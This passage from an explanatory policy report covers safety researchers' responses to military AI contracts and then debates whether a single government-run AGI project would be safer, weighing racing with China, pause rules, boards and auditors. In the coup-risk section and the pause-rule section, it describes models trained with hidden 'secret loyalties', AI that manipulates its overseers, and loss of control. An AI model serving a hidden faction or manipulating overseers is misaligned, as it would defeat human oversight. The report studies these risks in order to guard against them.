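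These surveys are a poor guide to safety teams today. They didn't single out safety researchers, and the CSET questions were about projects a worker could join or turn down. An "any lawful use" contract covers a model that hundreds of people have already helped build, including some who would never have chosen a military project. An AI professional who was neutral about defense work in 2020 might feel differently about such a contract.

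### Did Anthropic gain researchers?

If many researchers dislike unrestricted military work, Anthropic's refusal should have made it easier for the company to hire them. Consistent with that idea, Max Schwarzer, OpenAI's vice president of research, announced in early March that he was joining Anthropic, within days of OpenAI's classified deal. But he said he wanted to get back to hands-on research in reinforcement learning, a method of training models through rewards, according to exchange4media's *OpenAI’s VP of Research Max Schwarzer joins Anthropic* (2026). He also looked forward to supporting friends at Anthropic "at this important time", which might refer to the dispute with the government but doesn't show that the dispute was why he moved.

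Anthropic was also attracting researchers long before it refused the department's terms. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks tech workers' careers, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse. For Google DeepMind, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1. About 80% of the people Anthropic had hired at least two years earlier were still there, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. If the refusal helped Anthropic recruit or keep safety researchers, these trends would have to change for that group in particular.

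Even if Anthropic clearly gained researchers, safety overall wouldn't necessarily benefit. A researcher who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic still works on safety, so the field loses little. But such moves would leave fewer cautious people at the labs running models on classified networks, where Anthropic lost its place.

Turner left Google but stayed in alignment research. He declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team and became an independent researcher.

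### Who can get a clearance?

Some safety researchers are willing to do classified work but aren't allowed to. Only US citizens, not permanent residents, can hold a US security clearance. A non-citizen with rare skills can sometimes get a limited authorization for a specific contract if no suitable citizen is readily available. This authorization doesn't cover top secret information, intelligence or nuclear weapons design, so it would be little use for the most sensitive AI testing.

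A U.S. citizen may still not get a security clearance, because investigators also consider close relatives abroad, debts and recent illegal drug use. A naturalized citizen whose parents live in China can qualify, but may face a longer and less certain review than a colleague without foreign ties.

These rules matter more in AI than in many other industries because so many of its researchers come from abroad. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022, 37% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in the United States and 38% had earned theirs in China. Many of those who studied abroad have since become citizens, so these figures overstate how many researchers the rules exclude. In the CSET survey, 81% of those who reported their citizenship were American. That figure may be too high for the industry as a whole, since foreigners had less reason to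 answer questions about working for the US military, and neither source's figures are specific to safety teams.

The problem is probably worse for Google DeepMind, which is based in London. Liguori, for example, is Italian. A British researcher can get a British clearance, but it doesn't automatically give access to American secrets.

A lab that promises to involve cleared safety researchers may not be able to send the people who know the model best. The expert on a model's deceptive behavior might be a Canadian who can study the commercial version but can't see what the government version did on a classified network.

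### The case for staying

The biggest attraction of defense work for respondents in the CSET survey was "doing cutting-edge research on complex problems", Catherine Aiken told Axios in *AI talent appears open to working on defense* (2020). Patriotism also motivated some respondents, and those who felt positive about defense projects valued the chance to influence the Defense Department. A safety researcher might reasonably conclude that the military will use AI anyway and that careful people should help it.

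Hassabis makes a similar case for staying inside a company. He tried and failed to get DeepMind a more independent legal structure within Google. He later told his biographer that a governance board probably wouldn't do the right thing in a crisis, and that it was more useful to build trust with Google's leaders so that he would be "at the table" when a safety issue came up.

Turner replies that Hassabis had influence inside Google, and the company still signed a contract with no binding limits. He doubts that senior staff who couldn't win a single enforceable term in such a clear case would ever win one. He also argues that people who stay after a company crosses their stated limits teach its leaders that they won't act on future objections.

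This is a strong argument about the military contract but a weaker one about safety work in general. Google's leaders had reason to fear retaliation if they refused the government, but they face no such threat in most decisions about testing a model or delaying its release. Insiders who lose the argument over a contract could still win many of those decisions. Google also left the drone swarm contest in February after an internal ethics review, which Turner counts in the company's favor.

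The court brief is probably the best evidence in favor of staying. It worried defense officials because its signers still worked at Google and might push the company to back out. Signatures from former employees would have been easier to dismiss. But a threat to leave works only if people sometimes carry it out, and it works best when those people are hard to replace.

Many of the critics would have accepted some defense work. Turner signed the April letter even though he didn't think a ban on all classified contracts was the right demand, and his own proposal allowed logistics, translation and missile defense. A lab that won enforceable limits might therefore keep people like him while still selling to the military, though it might not keep them for long. Turner had been considering leaving since February, and thinks he would have stayed only a few more months if Google hadn't signed.

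## Would a government-run AI project be safer?

Alex Turner tried to limit what the government could do with Google's models. Some people who worry about the same technology want to put the government in charge of it, through a single national project to build the most powerful AI. No such project is publicly known to exist, so the debate relies on argument and on analogies, mostly with nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) contends that these analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

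### Who has proposed one?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government-run project in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches people at every mental task. He expected the labs to merge "voluntarily" rather than be nationalized outright. Cloud companies would join them under something like a defense contract, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He presented this mainly as a forecast, but he also thought the alternatives were worse.

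That November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) put a "Manhattan Project-like program" at the top of its recommendations. The commission, which advises Congress, said the program should be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It named two steps, neither of which concerns safety: multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and a "DX" rating that would require suppliers to fill the project's orders before nearly all others. When Axios (2025) asked about losing control of AGI, commissioner Michael Kuiken acknowledged "risks along the way" but said he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese government.

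Later proposals give the government different roles. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year. Most of the energy, defense and security experts they asked doubted that the government could run an AI project well from day to day. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) therefore proposes that companies build the AI while officials supervise security, control of the models and the chain of command. Belfield prefers a partnership between companies, the United States and its allies that would start with a pilot and absorb other frontier projects over time. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) calls for taking AI away from "oligarchs".

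The Trump administration has shown little sign of taking up any of these ideas. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

### The case for a single project

A lab that stops to fix a safety problem may fall behind a competitor. A single government project would have no domestic competitor, so its leaders could decide to "spend some of our lead" on safety, as Aschenbrenner puts it, without getting several companies to agree. He doubts that ordinary regulation could keep up if AI began improving itself and the situation changed every week. One project should also be easier to guard than several, though it would attract more determined spies.

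Fewer projects also mean fewer chances for someone to lose control of a model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every project has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. With five independent projects, the chance that at least one causes a disaster would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, compared with 5% for a single project. The real difference would be smaller because labs use similar methods and would tend to fail in similar ways.

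This calculation assumes that any failure is a disaster for everyone. If a failure can be contained, having several labs may be safer, since one lab's researchers can spot a flaw that another's missed, and a safe model may help stop an unsafe one. With a single project, a wrong belief about how to align AI would affect every frontier model in the country, and nobody outside the project would have a comparable model to test that belief on.

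Competition between labs can also improve safety. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that rival labs scrutinize each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. It adds that teams inside one project might still race each other, and that regulation could slow a race between private labs. The safety gain from ending domestic competition may therefore be modest.

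### Would China speed up?

Replacing competing American labs with a single government project could intensify the race with China. Forethought reasons that pooling America's chips in one project should increase the country's lead and let it slow down later, when AI becomes most dangerous. But China might respond by pooling its own chips, and might do so faster. Bureaucracy could also slow the American project, as could Chinese interference such as a blockade of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

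Politics might then prevent the project from using whatever lead it had to pause, because leaders who had justified the project as a race against China would find it hard to announce one. Forethought can't tell whether the net effect would be more racing or less, but its best guess is more.

Harris and Harris agree that China would notice the project, because nobody could hide its electricity use. They expect China to respond by speeding up its own work and attempting sabotage. But they argue that China is already trying about as hard as it can, and would also sabotage a private lab that got close to success. If they are right, centralizing would provoke little extra effort. However, they also want the project to include offensive operations against Chinese AI from the first day, which they admit risks escalation. These operations would give China a reason to retaliate that a purely defensive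 project wouldn't.

### Could its leaders seize power?

Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs help from soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom may refuse. AI that could do their work would weaken this check. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner says the head of a private lab could stage a coup without the staff's cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them.

Forethought gives several reasons why a single project would increase the danger:

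- Private labs have to sell their best models to keep up with each other. A project without rivals could reserve its best model for its own leaders.
- No other Western group would have a model powerful enough to resist.
- Fewer outside experts would be able to discover "secret loyalties", meaning hidden training that makes a model serve one person or group.
- The project and the government would be so closely connected that neither could act as an independent check on the other.

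For these reasons, Forethought's best guess is that centralizing would do more harm than good, though it calls the question very uncertain. It puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which it says is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who thinks such a catastrophe is much more likely, and that a single project would reduce the risk, could accept the argument about coups and still favor centralizing.

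Aschenbrenner replies that the alternative to a government project is to let chief executives hold the same power with less supervision. He argues that the American armed forces could already take over the country, but that laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained them for centuries. This is a good objection to leaving labs unsupervised, but it is less reassuring about a government project, because officers' refusals would matter less if machines carried out the orders.

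Harris and Harris share some of this worry. They warn that a political appointee in office for four years could end up with more power than any leader in history. They want major decisions to require approval from several people, and they want these checks in place before the project needs them. They still prefer an American project to a Chinese one, which they think would have no such checks.

Forethought suggests a much narrower project, which could only pretrain and safety-test models and would have to share its near-best ones with several companies that would adapt and sell them. This would spread some of the power, but Forethought asks what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring the rules later. AI 2040's *Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, would spread power much further by making all AI research public and letting dozens of companies reach the frontier. It would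 also delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040.

Allies might provide another check. Belfield argues that an allied project would be more legitimate and less open to misuse than one run by big technology companies or a single state. But in September 2026 the White House was asking American labs to withhold new models from Britain's testers, so it seems unlikely to give allies a say in building them.

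### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven features that would make a central AI project safer, but takes no position on whether to centralize AI development. Most of these features don't depend on having only one project.

| Feature | What today's ties provide | Would it need a single project? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting dangers and protecting dissent | Some duties to warn officials and some legal protection, limited by secrecy | No |
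| Rules for pausing | Labs can pause themselves, but share no rule | No, but one project could adopt them more easily |
| A board with binding authority | Nothing comparable | No, but it would need a law |
| Auditors and a separate risk team | Voluntary testing and general government watchdogs | No |
| A unit for tracking rivals and planning for crises | Intelligence agencies could do it; any plans are secret | No |
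| Technology to verify treaties | No dedicated public program tied to these contracts | No |
| Limits on AI doing AI research | Voluntary limits at individual labs | No, but competition works against them |

### Who could stop a training run?

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's pause rules, any technical employee who saw an imminent danger could have a training run halted, much as a Toyota worker can stop the assembly line by pulling a cord. The employee would contact one designated senior colleague, who would avoid using the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. A written justification might follow within the hour, and a credible warning would reach the project's board a few hours later. The president could also order a halt.

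These rules would also give a spy an easy way to cause delays. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the damage by requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour.

To restart, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low. The project would also need one before pretraining, after pretraining, before using the model internally, and before giving it access to more systems or data. A supermajority of the board would have to agree at each of these points.

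Today's labs can pause, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, but each company decided for itself, and its competitors could carry on. Government ties haven't changed this. Trump's voluntary program doesn't let officials stop a training run, and the contract terms in his June memorandum would make it harder to pause a model the military already depends on.

A central project could apply one set of limits without a less cautious American lab overtaking it. But Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody yet knows how to write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that a project following these rules would probably have to pause. That fits badly with the commission's proposal, because Congress would be funding a race while imposing rules likely to stop the American project.

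### A board that can say no

Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to create a civilian board of technical experts with the legal power to block training a model at a new scale or using a finished model for certain kinds of research inside the project. Irreversible decisions would require a supermajority. The board would judge only whether a model was technically safe, so it could not stop the government from using a reliable model for mass surveillance.

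Past boards have had varying amounts of power. In 1945, the Manhattan Project's Interim Committee could only advise the president, and the four physicists on its scientific panel weren't full members. The board that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons facilities can require the Department of Energy to respond to its recommendations, but the department can reject them. Hastings-Woodhouse considers the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which makes binding rules for reactors, the closest model. Even that commission is exposed to politics, since Trump dismissed one of its members, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025.

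No current arrangement comes close to a government-run AI project. In October 2026, Trump named four officials, including Emil Michael of the Department of Defense, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force has no statutory authority and no budget. The safety accord that several companies signed shortly before he named them is one page long and has no penalties or timeline.

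Congress could create a board with binding authority without taking over the labs. Forethought suggests requiring private labs to get a central body's approval before training much more capable AI, and Belfield proposes that regulators eventually approve large training runs in advance. A board might be more independent if the labs stayed private. The Atomic Energy Commission went easy on reactors it wanted to succeed, and a government that owned the only AI project would have an even larger stake in the result.

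### Protecting people who object

Hastings-Woodhouse recommends dissent channels that have to resolve the dispute rather than merely inform managers. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews a technical objection, and the employee can appeal. In an AI project, a representative could present the case to keep the employee anonymous.

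Turner had no such process at Google, where senior staff never gave him the assessment that Demis Hassabis had told them to make. A defense contract could require one, but the known agreements don't appear to.

Hastings-Woodhouse warns that the "substantial and specific danger" covered by the whistleblower law for defense contractors may be hard to prove for AI, because experts disagree so much about the risks. One proposed reform would protect anyone with a "reasonable belief" that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. Congress could pass it now, and it would help staff at today's labs and in any future government project.

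Officials could also do more to hear from researchers directly. Harris and Harris say dozens of people in labs and government complained to them that the labs' policy teams filter what officials learn. Harris and Harris want project overseers to talk constantly with technical staff, and they want staff to have a duty to report problems.

In one respect, though, a single project would make dissent harder. Turner could quit Google and still work on alignment elsewhere. A researcher who left the only American frontier project would lose access to the most important models, and secrecy laws could prevent them from explaining why. The Manhattan Project shows how little internal protest may achieve. In the Franck Report and the Szilard Petition, many of its scientists objected to using the bomb on Japan, but the United States dropped it anyway.

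### Auditors, rivals and automated research

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes separating the people who estimate the risk of catastrophe from those who decide whether to accept it. A different team would audit whether the safety rules worked, perhaps under a special inspector general with technical staff. Government testers already do some of this work, but labs can decline to take part. A special inspector general could also cover private contractors, though Trump's dismissal of more than a dozen inspectors general shows how insecure the job can be.

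The unit that tracks foreign progress would be separate from the teams building AI, so that those teams couldn't exaggerate a threat to justify moving faster. Several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that they had taken too many risks because they misjudged how close Germany was to a bomb. The unit would also plan for crises, including an attempted coup by people inside the project. Intelligence agencies could do this work now, but the NSA would be a poor choice because it also uses the labs' models.

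If the United States and China ever agreed to slow AI development, each would want proof that the other was complying. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes developing verification technology at a national laboratory, outside the secret project, so that other countries could help. One approach is to build chips that block forbidden computations, and an early study estimated that convincing prototypes would take about 18 months of concerted work. Rivals have cooperated on verification before. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists jointly tested ways to monitor nuclear explosions. A RAND strategy summarized by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473* also includes verification technology and crisis plans, without requiring a single project.

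The last feature is a limit on how much AI can speed up AI research. Hastings-Woodhouse reasons that if AI made development 30 times faster, people might need to do at least 30 times as much checking to keep up. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models to speed up AI research is a small voluntary step, and a lab that went much further alone could quickly fall behind. A national project could set itself a stricter limit, and a law could set one for every American lab, but neither would bind labs in China.
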